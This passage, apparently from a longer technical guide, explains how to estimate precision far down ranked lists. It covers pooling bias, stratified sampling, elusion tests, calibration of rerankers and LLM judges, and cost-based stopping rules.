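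Models sometimes make fewer errors as questions get narrower. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-question conversations with models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In law, medicine and research, where the models had to cite sources, the share of unsupported claims rose over the conversation. In programming, errors became less common. They explain that the programming conversations began with broad requests to build something and moved on to smaller ones, such as fixing a single function. The scoring may also have contributed, because one invented function made a whole programming answer count as wrong, so shorter answers had fewer chances to fail. In the other subjects, they scored each claim separately.

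They attribute the rise in the other subjects to models building on their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer appeared again later. But the later questions may also have been harder. To check, one could ask the third question in a new conversation, reworded to make sense on its own. If the answer is just as poor, the question is probably hard for the model. If it is better, something in the earlier conversation was making the answer worse.

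## How can precision at lower ranks be measured?

Search engines usually sort documents by their estimated probability of being relevant. The probability ranking principle is the rule that this order is best. Robertson showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977) that it holds only under certain assumptions. The *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) lists two: one document's usefulness doesn't depend on any other's, and people read the results in order.

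If a document with a 30% chance of being relevant is just above one with a 60% chance, swapping them helps anyone who stops reading between the two and makes no difference to anyone else. After all such swaps, each document is at most as likely to be relevant as the one above it, so precision can only fall or stay level down the list. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) relies on this when it samples documents less often at lower ranks.

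According to Robertson, the principle's main weakness is that it considers each document separately. If the first ten results are copies of one news report, all ten may be relevant, but the last nine are useless because they repeat the first. The principle also doesn't guarantee that a real system's probabilities are right.

### When precision doesn't fall steadily

Robertson (2007), in *On score distributions and relevance*, worked out what the scores must look like for precision to fall all the way down. At an exact score t, the odds that a candidate is a hit are

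G / (1 − G) × h(t) / m(t),

where G is the base rate, and h(t) and m(t) are the heights at t of the score distributions of hits and misses. The base rate is the same at every score, so precision falls steadily only if h(t) / m(t) keeps shrinking as the score drops.

The same condition describes the shape of the curve that plots recall against fallout (the share of all misses seen so far) at each rank. Precision is falling wherever the curve gets flatter. Where the curve gets steeper, the candidates are better than those just above them.

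Two normal distributions with the same spread always meet the condition. It fails at the top of the list if the scores of misses vary more than those of hits, as in the earlier best-of-N example where the top-scored answers were probably wrong, and at the bottom if the scores of hits vary more. In Robertson's example, relevant documents have a mean score of 2.5 and a variance of 1.2, and irrelevant ones have a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 1. Precision starts to rise again below a score of −1.7, but no reader would notice because only about 1 in 4,000 irrelevant documents score that low.

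Robertson expects good systems to meet the condition, because shuffling the faulty part of the list would improve any system that doesn't, and reordering that part would improve it more. But you need test results from that part of the list to know where the fault is.

### Why standard tests say little about depth

Most tests of search systems concentrate on the first page. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) used nDCG at 10 as its main measure. It adds up the relevance grades of the first ten results, giving lower ranks less weight, and divides by the highest possible total. Two systems with the same first ten results get the same score, even if one returns nothing relevant after that. A longer cutoff helps only a little, because in the usual version rank 100 has 15% of the weight of rank 1.

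People also judge few documents from further down. The TREC test used 138 million passages, far too many to judge for each query, so organizers of such tests collect the top results from all participating systems and have people judge only those. Retrieval researchers call this *pooling*, and by "pool" they mean only the judged documents, not the whole collection. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a multilingual test collection, pooled systems' top 25, 50 or 100 documents, depending on the query and the system.

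Researchers usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant, which can make precision appear to decline when it doesn't. Suppose 20% of a new system's results at ranks 51 to 100 are relevant, but judges have seen only a third of those results because older systems didn't find the rest. If that third is typical, measured precision is less than 7%. Leaving out the unjudged documents tends to overstate precision instead, because other systems also ranked the judged ones high.

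Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured this bias with 11 search systems. They counted documents as irrelevant if only one family of systems had found them. On a collection of COVID-19 research, this caused 10 pairwise reversals in the ranking of systems and lowered one system's nDCG at 10 by up to 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1. On another collection, it caused no reversals.

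Their remedy is to have a language model judge every document that appears in any system's first 100 results. This removed all the reversals, but it works better for comparing systems than for measuring precision at lower ranks. Two language models disagreed about 27% of the COVID-19 documents, yet their judgments ranked the systems similarly. Such errors matter more in a range of ranks with few relevant documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the others, the measured precision is about 6% instead of 1%.

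### When people test only the top candidates

The same gap arises when a laboratory tests only its top molecules. Machine-learning researchers call results like these *selective labels*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious scan get the definitive test, doctors don't learn how many sick patients had a normal scan.

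Retraining the model on these results doesn't fill the gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which all the cases a model accepts are of one type and all succeed, so the next model's training data contain no failures and no cases of other types. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case for a single candidate, in which its score is too low, so nobody tests it and the score stays wrong.

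That paper proposes testing some rejected candidates at a known rate that doesn't depend on their scores. Choosing at random among the candidates above the cutoff isn't enough, because those below it still have no chance of being tested. The invented laboratory from the first section could set aside 5 of its 50 monthly tests for molecules chosen at random from the rest of the list. But only about 0.1% of those molecules are hits, so these tests would find a hit roughly once every 17 years.

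### Random samples within rank bands

The laboratory can learn more by dividing its tests among rank bands:

1. Choose the bands, and the number of tests for each, before seeing any results.
2. Pick molecules at random within each band, not the highest-ranked or most promising ones.
3. Test them, and divide the hits by the tests to estimate each band's precision.
4. Multiply each precision by the number of molecules in the band to estimate its hits.

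Suppose the laboratory spends a year's 600 tests this way on ranks 101 to 100,000.

| Ranks | Molecules | Tests | Hits found | Estimated precision | Estimated hits in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 54 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 180 |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 450 |

The estimated total is 684 hits among 99,900 molecules, or 0.68%. Dividing the 17 hits by the 600 tests would give 2.8%, which is four times too high because the better bands are overrepresented among the tests.

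Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show that this kind of weighted average is unbiased however the tests are divided, as long as that is fixed in advance. They recommend starting by dividing the tests in proportion to band size. Here, that would put about 540 tests in the last band and only 5 in the first, which suits an estimate of the overall average but not a comparison of bands. They also tried using early results to decide where to collect more results. On one set of AI-written answers, this often made the estimates more accurate, but the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

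Estimates for very wide bands are fragile. The single hit in the last band adds 450 to the estimated total of 684 hits, which would be 234 without it. The 95% interval for one hit in 200 tests is about 0.01% to 2.8%, so that band could contain about 11 to 2,500 hits.

Sampling can also work without bands. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes choosing items with probability proportional to their scores. Each result is then weighted by the inverse of that probability, so a hit with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 hits. This method concentrates tests where hits are common, but a rare hit from the bottom of the list can dominate the estimate.

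### The elusion test

Lawyers use a similar method to estimate what they missed. In many lawsuits, software ranks a party's documents by likely relevance, and reviewers read from the top until they decide to stop. An *elusion test* then estimates the share of relevant documents among those they did not read. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes elusion as "precision in the unreviewed documents".

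*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example with 5 million documents. Reviewers have marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left 4 million unread.

1. The team draws a random sample of 2,000 unread documents.
2. Reviewers read them and find 40 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 2%.
3. Applied to all 4 million, that rate implies 80,000 missed documents.
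4. Estimated recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. In the example, further samples show that only 90% of the documents they accepted were relevant, and that 40% of those they rejected were also relevant. The review therefore found 225,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of only 37%.

The same thing happened in a real review of 45,004 documents, according to a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave that Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. The elusion test estimated recall at 100%, but a random sample from the whole collection estimated it at 64%. That sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 74%, still far below 100%.

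O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, found similar errors in an Irish lawsuit. On five topics, estimated recall was 16 to 36 percentage points higher with the elusion test than with samples that also covered documents already reviewed. Two of the authors had developed a competitor to the tool tested. Estimated recall also changed when an independent reviewer reread the same elusion samples, falling from 91% to 40% on one topic and rising from 67% to 93% on another.

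Courts differ on how much sampling they require. According to ACEDS, judges in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices rejected plans to sample only the unread documents. *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied* (Berman, 2026) describes an August 2026 case in which the parties had agreed to sample the documents marked irrelevant. The court refused to also require samples of those marked relevant and those excluded before the review.

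Elusion tests are least informative when hits are rare. After testing 100 molecules, the invented laboratory still has 976 hits to find among the remaining 999,900. Elusion is about 0.1%, which sounds excellent even though recall is only 2.4%. A random sample of 2,000 of the remaining molecules would contain about two hits on average. About one such sample in seven would contain no hits, and the estimated recall would then be 100%.

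The test also averages over everything discarded, so it gives little information about the next band, which is probably better than the rest. Lewis and colleagues showed that if a team checks recall against the same sample after every batch and stops at the first good result, recall will usually fall short of the target.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the laboratory randomly samples 50 molecules from a large band and finds 5 hits. Its best estimate of the band's precision is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 21%. This comes from Wilson's formula, one of the standard methods that *Ensemble Threshold Calibration for Stable Sensitivity Control* (2025) lists:

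[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured hit rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. If the band contained only those 50 molecules, its precision would be exactly 10%, and the interval would matter only for predictions about similar molecules.

| Tests | 95% interval if 10% are hits | Highest plausible hit rate if none are hits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 5.8% |
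| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 9.2% to 10.9% | 0.06% |

Running ten times as many tests makes the interval only about three times narrower. Fifty tests are too few to tell most neighboring bands apart. If one band has a true precision of 10% and the next has 5%, fifty tests in each will produce at least as many hits in the worse band as in the better one about 22% of the time. The laboratory needs about 430 tests in each band for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is consistent with the enzyme campaign described earlier, where the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests.

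The last column of the table follows a simple rule. If the true hit rate is p, the chance of finding no hits in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the three worst score bins in the D4 receptor study, with no hits in 106 tests, the limit is 2.8%, more than eight times the library's estimated base rate.

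The same reasoning works at the top of a list, where nearly every candidate may pass. *SemReuse* (2026) uses it to calculate that 59 successes in a row are needed to support a claim of at least 95% precision with 95% confidence, however large the band is.

A team that can't run hundreds of tests per band can fit one smooth curve to all its results, as the D4 chemists did. Results from neighboring bands then help estimate each band's precision. But if the curve can only fall with rank, it will hide any stretch where precision rises, such as the ranks just below a cluster of scoring artifacts.

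## Can the scores of low-ranked candidates be trusted?

Few teams can run hundreds of tests in every rank band, so the score is often all they know about a candidate far down the list. Low scores may still put candidates in a useful order, but they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more when read as probabilities. You can't detect this error from the scores alone.

### How a good ranking can have bad probabilities

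A ranking depends only on which scores are higher. If a model gives three molecules a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of being hits, and their true chances are 9%, 3% and 1%, the ranking is correct but the probabilities are 10 to 30 times too high.

The way engineers train ranking models often makes their scores unreliable. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) explains that common training methods ignore any shift that affects all of a query's scores equally, so the model learns which documents should score higher than others, but not how high the scores should be. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) reports results for rerankers of six sizes. Those that learned from pairs of documents ranked best at the largest size, but a measure that also depends on the gaps between scores got worse between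 150 million and 400 million parameters and was still poor at 1 billion. The paper suggests that learning to order pairs conflicts with calibration in larger models.

Probabilities can also be too extreme. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of a candidate as separate evidence. Its ranking tends to be right, but its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. For instance, if two features carry the same information, it counts that information twice. When hits and misses are equally common, counting all the evidence twice turns a true 90% into 98.8% and a true 10% into 1.2%.

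Low-ranked candidates get scores that are too low if the model's scores are too extreme, and too high if the model was trained on data with too many hits. The same model can have both faults, so a low score may be wrong in either direction.

### A model that ranks code for review

De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, describe a system that searches open-source C and C++ projects for memory-safety vulnerabilities. In one evaluation they report, a model's mean stated probability was 0.35, but the true rate was 0.005. They conclude that such scores should be used to rank candidates, not to decide which ones are real.

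The system first uses fixed rules to pick out functions with risky-looking memory operations. Intern-Decision-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, then scores each one. It returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In tests on known vulnerabilities, a vulnerable function outscored an unrelated harmless one about 73% of the time, but it outscored its own repaired version in only 30 of 71 pairs and tied in 16. One repair changed a single token and lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.294.

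With a cutoff of 0.5, the model flagged 15% of the vulnerable functions and 6% of the harmless ones. If 1 function in 200 is vulnerable and these rates hold, a flagged function has about a 1.2% chance of being vulnerable.

The model was modestly useful as a ranker. De Wachter and colleagues took 75 publicly known vulnerabilities from projects where their own search had found nothing, and ran the system on the code as it was just before each repair. The fixed rules and limits on the number of candidates removed all but 18 of the vulnerable functions before scoring. The model placed 16 of those 18 in the top 25 for their project, 1.4 times the 11.1 expected in random order. Random order would do that well at most about 1% of the time. The gain in the top 10 was smaller, with 9 functions instead of 7.0, and could easily be due to chance. Many of these lists were short, with a median of 60 functions,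 so ranking could not help much.

The lists from their main search gave a much larger figure. The top 10 places held 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, 7.5 times as many as expected from random order. De Wachter and colleagues call this a selection-biased upper bound because they counted only lists that contained a confirmed vulnerability, and reviewers had read those lists from the top. A real vulnerability at rank 500 didn't count if nobody read it. Even if the scores had been worthless, every confirmed vulnerability would have been in the top 10 if reviewers had read only the first 10 functions on each list.

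The rejected candidates suggest the same bias. They were on average 12% of the way down their lists, slightly closer to the top than the confirmed vulnerabilities, which averaged 14%. Both groups were near the top largely because people looked there.

### Correcting for the base rate

Hits are often so rare that engineers add copies of them to the training data, or remove misses, until the two are about equally common. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examines how this harms calibration. Even if the model's probabilities are right for the balanced data, they are far too high for the real pool.

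Elkan gives a correction for this, as do Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate).

Suppose a model is well calibrated on data where half the cases are hits, and a team uses it on a pool where 0.5% are. The base-rate odds of a hit fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 199, so the odds the model gives each candidate have to be divided by 199. A stated probability of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of 19 to 199, or a probability of 19 / 218 (8.7%).

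| Stated probability | Corrected probability | Tests per hit, as stated | Tests per hit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.7% | about 1 | about 11 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2 | 200 |
| 35% | 0.27% | about 3 | about 370 |
| 5% | 0.026% | 20 | about 3,800 |

The correction keeps the candidates in the same order but changes the estimate of how much worse the lower ones are. A candidate with a stated probability of 95% seems less than three times as good as one at 35%, but is about 32 times as good. A team that trusts the stated probabilities will therefore go too far down the list.

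The correction assumes that hits in the pool resemble hits in the training data, that misses resemble misses, and that only their proportions have changed. This assumption fails if the training data contains only misses that are easy to recognize. It also fails if the team filters the pool first, as De Wachter and colleagues did with their rules. The filter removes the most obviously harmless functions, so the remaining misses look more like hits than those in the training data. The corrected probabilities will then still be too high, even if the team knows the base rate after filtering.

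A team that doesn't know the new base rate can estimate it from the scores. Saerens and colleagues start with the old base rate, correct every probability, use the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. In a simulation where 10% of cases were positive, the method estimated 14.7% on average. That error alone would make low probabilities about one and a half times too high.

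*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applied the method to language models that judge whether answers are correct, and it did worse there. It helped in simulations where only the proportion of correct answers changed. When the judges moved to a different kind of task, it made their probabilities worse in 49% of cases, and worse on average. The method had only 16 scores from each new task, which may explain part of the failure. Verifying a random sample of candidates is a safer way to estimate the base rate, but the sample must be large when hits are rare.

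### Why average calibration error hides the low end

Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort candidates into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and calculate

Σ (share of candidates in the bin) × |hit rate in the bin − average stated probability in the bin|.

Suppose the invented laboratory's model gives almost all of its million molecules a 1% chance of being a hit, when the true rate is 0.1%. The calibration error is only about 0.009, which looks excellent, but the laboratory will need 1,000 tests per hit instead of the 100 it planned. For candidates given a 50% chance, the same error would mean a true chance of 49.1%, and each hit would take only about 2% more tests than planned.

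*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses a similar tenfold error to show that the measure depends on the scale of the probabilities. Bins cause another problem, because every candidate with a stated chance below 10% falls into the same one. If half of those candidates have a stated chance of 1% and half have 5%, but all have a true chance of 3%, the errors cancel and the bin appears perfectly calibrated.

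Bins that each hold the same number of candidates help because they divide the crowded low end more finely. A team can also test candidates from a rank band and divide the number of hits their scores predict by the number it finds. The laboratory in the previous section tested 200 molecules from ranks 1,001 to 10,000 and found 4 hits. If their scores had added up to 20 expected hits, the scores would be about five times too high, but with so few hits, the true factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 13.

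### Recalibrating with few verified hits

A team with some verified candidates can use them to convert scores into better probabilities. The two most common methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Platt scaling adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b.

The slope a spreads the probabilities out or pulls them together, and b moves them all up or down. A computer finds the two values that best fit the verified results. The base-rate correction is the special case where a is 1 and b is the logarithm of the ratio of base-rate odds, about −5.3 in the example above.

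Isotonic regression fits a staircase instead of a smooth curve. It starts with the verified candidates in order of score and merges neighbors wherever the hit rate would fall as the score rises. Each step's probability is the hit rate of the candidates in it. The staircase can take any shape that never falls as scores rise, but fitting it requires more data than fitting a smooth curve.

Both methods are unreliable for low-scoring candidates when there are few verified hits. If the 200 lowest-scoring verified candidates include no hits, isotonic regression gives all of them a probability of 0, even though their true hit rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. Giving them all the same probability also discards their order.

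Platt scaling gives low-ranked candidates distinct probabilities, but mostly by extending a line from the top of the list, where the hits are. Two fits could both correct a stated 50% to 20% but give low-ranked candidates different probabilities because one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0.7.

| Stated probability | Corrected, slope 1 | Corrected, slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
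| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.2% |

Fifty tests of candidates near 80% aren't enough to reliably distinguish the two fits, which predict 25 and 20 hits. But near 0.1%, one fit predicts about 500 tests per hit and the other about 4,000.

Afrin and Shihab show how fragile such fits are. In their main test, eight small language models stated how likely an answer was to be correct. The researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 24 answers from one task, then applied each fit to another task. Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases and isotonic regression in 33%. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope fell to almost 0, so every answer got nearly the same probability.

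Temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope, did harm in just 9% of cases when the researchers fitted it on 16 answers from the new task. Fitting a single parameter takes less data, and these answers came from the right task. But temperature scaling leaves a stated 50% at 50%, so it can't lower all the probabilities in a pool where hits are rare.

### Are newer rerankers and judges better calibrated?

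In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model that it advertises as calibrated. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma et al., 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with human judgments of 2,786 pairs of queries and passages. People had judged only 66% of the passages relevant when Jev gave a probability of relevance above 90%. None of the models tested was well calibrated without adjustment.

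Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the pairs, and 158 of those were wrong. Exact zeros are a particular problem for low-ranked candidates, because no base-rate correction can raise them. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so candidates with chances of 0.1% and 0.4% look the same.

Platt scaling helped when there was plenty of data. After Zhuang and colleagues fitted it on 2,257 judged pairs from an earlier year, Jev's calibration error on the 2,786 pairs fell from 0.211 to 0.100. But on four collections in other subject areas, including COVID-19 research and news, the same adjustment raised Jev's average error from 0.175 to 0.206.

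The wording of the question also affects calibration. Dinzinger and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.075 when they asked Jev whether each document answered the query. When they asked instead whether the document was relevant, which they defined a little more loosely, the error rose to 0.224, though the quality of the ranking hardly changed. The first question was closer to the definition the human judges used.

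They also tested the opposite error, a base rate that is too low. They fitted Platt scaling to several rerankers on data with about one relevant passage per query, then used it on queries that had many more. The resulting probabilities were far too low. For one reranker, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 51 to about 6 out of 100 when they kept only passages with a probability of at least 50%.

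Language models that judge other models' answers have similar faults. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Tian, Han and colleagues found that these judges' stated confidence is often well above their accuracy. Better calibration would let a system send only the uncertain cases to human reviewers, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025).

These studies are weak evidence about how accurately models estimate very low probabilities. In the tests by Dinzinger and colleagues, about a quarter of the judged passages were relevant, so a model could do well on them and still confuse 0.1% with 1%.

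### What early failures reveal about the rest

A team learns more about its scores as it works down the list. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the ranker works on this pool. If the ranker works, 40% of the candidates the team is about to test are hits, and if it doesn't, 2% are. The first candidate then has a 21% chance of being a hit, the average of the two.

Now suppose the first ten candidates all fail. That would happen only 0.6% of the time if the ranker works (0.6 multiplied by itself ten times), but 82% of the time if it doesn't. The failures therefore favor the second explanation by about 135 to 1, and the chance that the ranker works falls from 50% to 0.7%. The next candidate's chance is

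0.007 × 40% + 0.993 × 2% = about 2.3%.

| Failures so far | Chance that the ranker works | Chance that the next candidate is a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 38% | 16% |
| 3 | 19% | 9% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

An early success would have the opposite effect. If the first candidate is a hit, the next one's chance rises to 38%.

The situation is different when a ranker's calibration is already known and its errors are independent from one candidate to the next. If each candidate has a 21% chance of success, ten failures in a row happen by chance about 9% of the time. The eleventh candidate still has a 21% chance, because the earlier failures provide no information about it.

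A calibration test that combines many lists can't distinguish these two situations, since 21% of the first candidates are hits in both. The situations differ in how the failures cluster. When the ranker either works or doesn't for a whole list, the first ten candidates all fail 41% of the time. Real rankers can behave this way. The ranking of math answers that Dughmi and colleagues tested worked on average but failed on some problems.

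Failures can slightly raise the chance that the next candidate is a hit. If a team knows that exactly 10 of 50 candidates are hits, and the order is random, each has a 20% chance at first. After 10 failures, all 10 hits are among the remaining 40, so the next candidate has a 25% chance.

How much the team learns from ten failures depends mainly on the hit rate it expected from a working ranker. Even if the team had been 90% sure that the ranker works, ten failures would reduce the next candidate's chance of being a hit to about 4%. But if a working ranker produces only 10% hits, ten failures are unsurprising. If the team again starts from even odds that the ranker works, the failures reduce the next candidate's chance only from 6% to about 4.4%.

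Failures far down the list are even weaker evidence. If a team can't tell whether its remaining candidates each have a 1% or a 0.1% chance of success, it needs about 330 failures in a row before the evidence favors 0.1% by 20 to 1. The team could spend several months testing at that depth before finding out that its scores were ten times too high.

A run of failures also doesn't show whether the ranker is poor, the pool contains almost no hits, or the verification is faulty. The laboratory can test the verification by running the assay on a few known hits. If the model wasn't trained on those molecules, the laboratory can also score them to see where they would rank. If the assay detects them and the model ranks them high, a shortage of hits in the pool becomes the more likely explanation.

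## When should one stop working down the list?

Checking the next candidate pays as long as

chance that it is a hit × value of a hit > cost of checking it.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give the example of a document that costs £5 to read and is worth £200 if it is relevant. Reading it pays if its chance of being relevant is above 5/200, or 2.5%.

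The decision to stop should depend on the next candidate's chance of being a hit rather than on the overall hit rate so far. Suppose the invented laboratory pays $200 per test and values a hit at $5,000, so it breaks even when 4% of tests find a hit. It estimates from its samples that precision is 6% in ranks 101 to 1,000 and 2% in ranks 1,001 to 10,000, so it should stop near rank 1,000. By then it has found about 78 hits, an overall hit rate of 7.8%. If it waited for the overall rate to fall to 4%, it would continue to about rank 2,900. The 1,900 extra tests would cost $380,000 and find about 38 hits, worth $190,000.

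The value of a hit can change as one works down the list. A chemist who needs one good starting point gains little from a second, and a tenth hit that resembles the first nine may be worth almost nothing. The stopping rule must therefore use the value of the next hit rather than the average value of a hit.

The rule can also stop too early if testing one candidate would help the team estimate the chances of the rest. In the earlier example of a ranker that may or may not work, the first candidate has a 21% chance of success. If the team breaks even at 25%, that test loses money on average. But a success would raise the next candidate's chance to 38%. If the list has at least two more such candidates, the possible gain from them outweighs the small expected loss on the first.

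### Going deeper or making new candidates

A team whose candidates come from a language model has another option, which is to generate more and check only the best of them. Dughmi and colleagues worked out when to do this for a system that needs one correct answer. Their theorem uses these quantities:

- c_rew is the cost of writing one new answer and scoring it.
- c_ver is the cost of checking one answer.
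- R is the score of a new answer, which varies from one answer to the next.
- h(R) is the chance that an answer with that score is correct.
- τ is the threshold, the lowest chance of success that justifies a check.

The threshold is the one value of τ for which

c_ver × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × c_rew.

E is the average over new answers, and max(h(R) − τ, 0) is how far an answer's chance of being correct exceeds the threshold τ, or 0 if it doesn't. Checking answers whose chance is above τ and discarding those below it minimizes the average total cost of getting a correct answer, which is then c_ver / τ.

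This is the basic rule with the value of a hit set to J, the average cost of getting a correct answer from scratch. A successful check saves the system that cost, so the expected saving from a check is h(R) × J, and the check breaks even when h(R) = c_ver / J. Solving the equation gives the J at which the expected saving from a new answer, minus the cost of any check, equals the cost of writing it.

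Suppose that 10% of answers score high and are correct half the time, the other 90% score low and are correct 5% of the time, and a check costs 10. If a new answer costs 1, only high scorers exceed the threshold:

10 × 0.1 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ = 0.25.

On average, the system writes 20 answers and checks the two that score high, for a total cost of 40. Checking every answer would cost about 116 per success.

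If a new answer costs 10, low scorers exceed the threshold too:

10 × [0.1 × (0.5 − τ) + 0.9 × (0.05 − τ)] = 10τ, so τ = 0.0475.

A success now costs about 211 on average if the system also checks low scorers, compared with 220 if it checks only high scorers. The low-scoring answers are no better than before, but replacing them now costs more. Checking them becomes the better choice when a new answer costs 9.

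The theorem assumes that new answers are always as good as earlier ones, which is false if a model starts repeating itself. It also doesn't allow for giving up. In the cheaper case, the system shouldn't start if a correct answer is worth less than 40.

### Searching without knowing the odds

In practice, nobody knows h(R) for a new problem. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, uses only the order of the scores and works in rounds:

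1. Write a batch of new answers and add them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds.
2. Rank them all by score.
3. Check them from the top until one is correct or the round's allowance of checks runs out.
4. If none was correct, start a larger round.

If checking an answer takes ten times as much work as writing one, the first round has 8 new answers and up to 6 checks, the second has 32 and up to 12, and the third has 64 and up to 24. Both numbers double in each later round. Easy problems therefore end after little work, and the early rounds add little to the total work on hard ones.

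If an answer's chance of success never falls as its score rises, ADAP's average cost is guaranteed to be at most 154 times that of the best policy chosen with knowledge of those chances. This limit is very loose. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one, if a check costs 100 times as much as a new answer, any algorithm will in some cases spend at least 25 times the minimum.

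In tests on the math and programming problems described earlier, ADAP did far better than its guarantee. Dughmi and colleagues compared it with fixed plans, which write and check the same number of answers for every problem. To always find a correct answer, a fixed plan needed at least 2.9 times ADAP's average budget for math and 5.5 times for programming. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in only 74% of math trials and 88% of programming trials.

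Most of the saving seems to come from spending less on easy problems. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by their known difficulty, which a real user wouldn't have in advance, and gave each group its own plan. This cost 13% less than ADAP for math and 7% more for programming.

These tests, too, left out the problems the model never solved. ADAP stops only when it finds a correct answer, so it would run forever on a problem the model can't solve. A user would have to add a spending limit, or a way to conclude from repeated failures that the model won't find an answer.

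### Cut-off methods in search

Search engineers have worked on a simpler version of the problem for more than two decades. In *ranked list truncation*, a program sets how many results to keep for each query, usually to maximize a measure that combines precision and recall. Early methods fitted curves to the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. Later methods trained neural networks to set the cut-off from the scores and other document features.

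Language models gave these methods a new use, because a model that answers questions from retrieved documents can do worse when it receives too many. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *List-aware Reranking-Truncation Joint Model for Search and Retrieval-augmented Generation* that cut-off programs are very sensitive to errors at the top of the list. If two irrelevant documents rank near the top, the program may cut the list there and lose the relevant ones below. They therefore trained one model to rank and cut at the same time.

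Cut-off methods can also limit how many documents a slow reranker has to score. Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods for this use in *Ranked List Truncation for Large Language Model-based Re-Ranking*. The table shows nDCG at 10, a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered, for one set of queries when RankLLaMA reranked the results of two retrievers.

| Documents reranked | Keyword search | SPLADE++, a stronger retriever |
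|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.720 |
| 20 | 0.612 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 0.697 | 0.771 |
| 1,000 | 0.762 | 0.768 |
| Best number for each query, chosen in hindsight | 0.804 (229 on average) | 0.820 (28 on average) |

The trained methods had no clear advantage over a well-chosen fixed number of documents. With the stronger retriever, 20 documents were enough, and reranking them took 0.6 seconds per query, compared with 30 seconds for 1,000 documents. One trained method, BiCut, kept only the first document or two at some settings and all 1,000 at another. The two methods Meng and colleagues examined more closely also failed to recognize the roughly 20% of queries that needed no reranking. The researchers suspect the methods had too little training data.

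The last row suggests that much better cut-offs exist, but a program probably couldn't do as well. Picking the best of 1,000 depths after seeing the relevance grades takes advantage of accidents in each ranking that nobody could predict, as in the optimizer's curse.

### Stopping at a target recall

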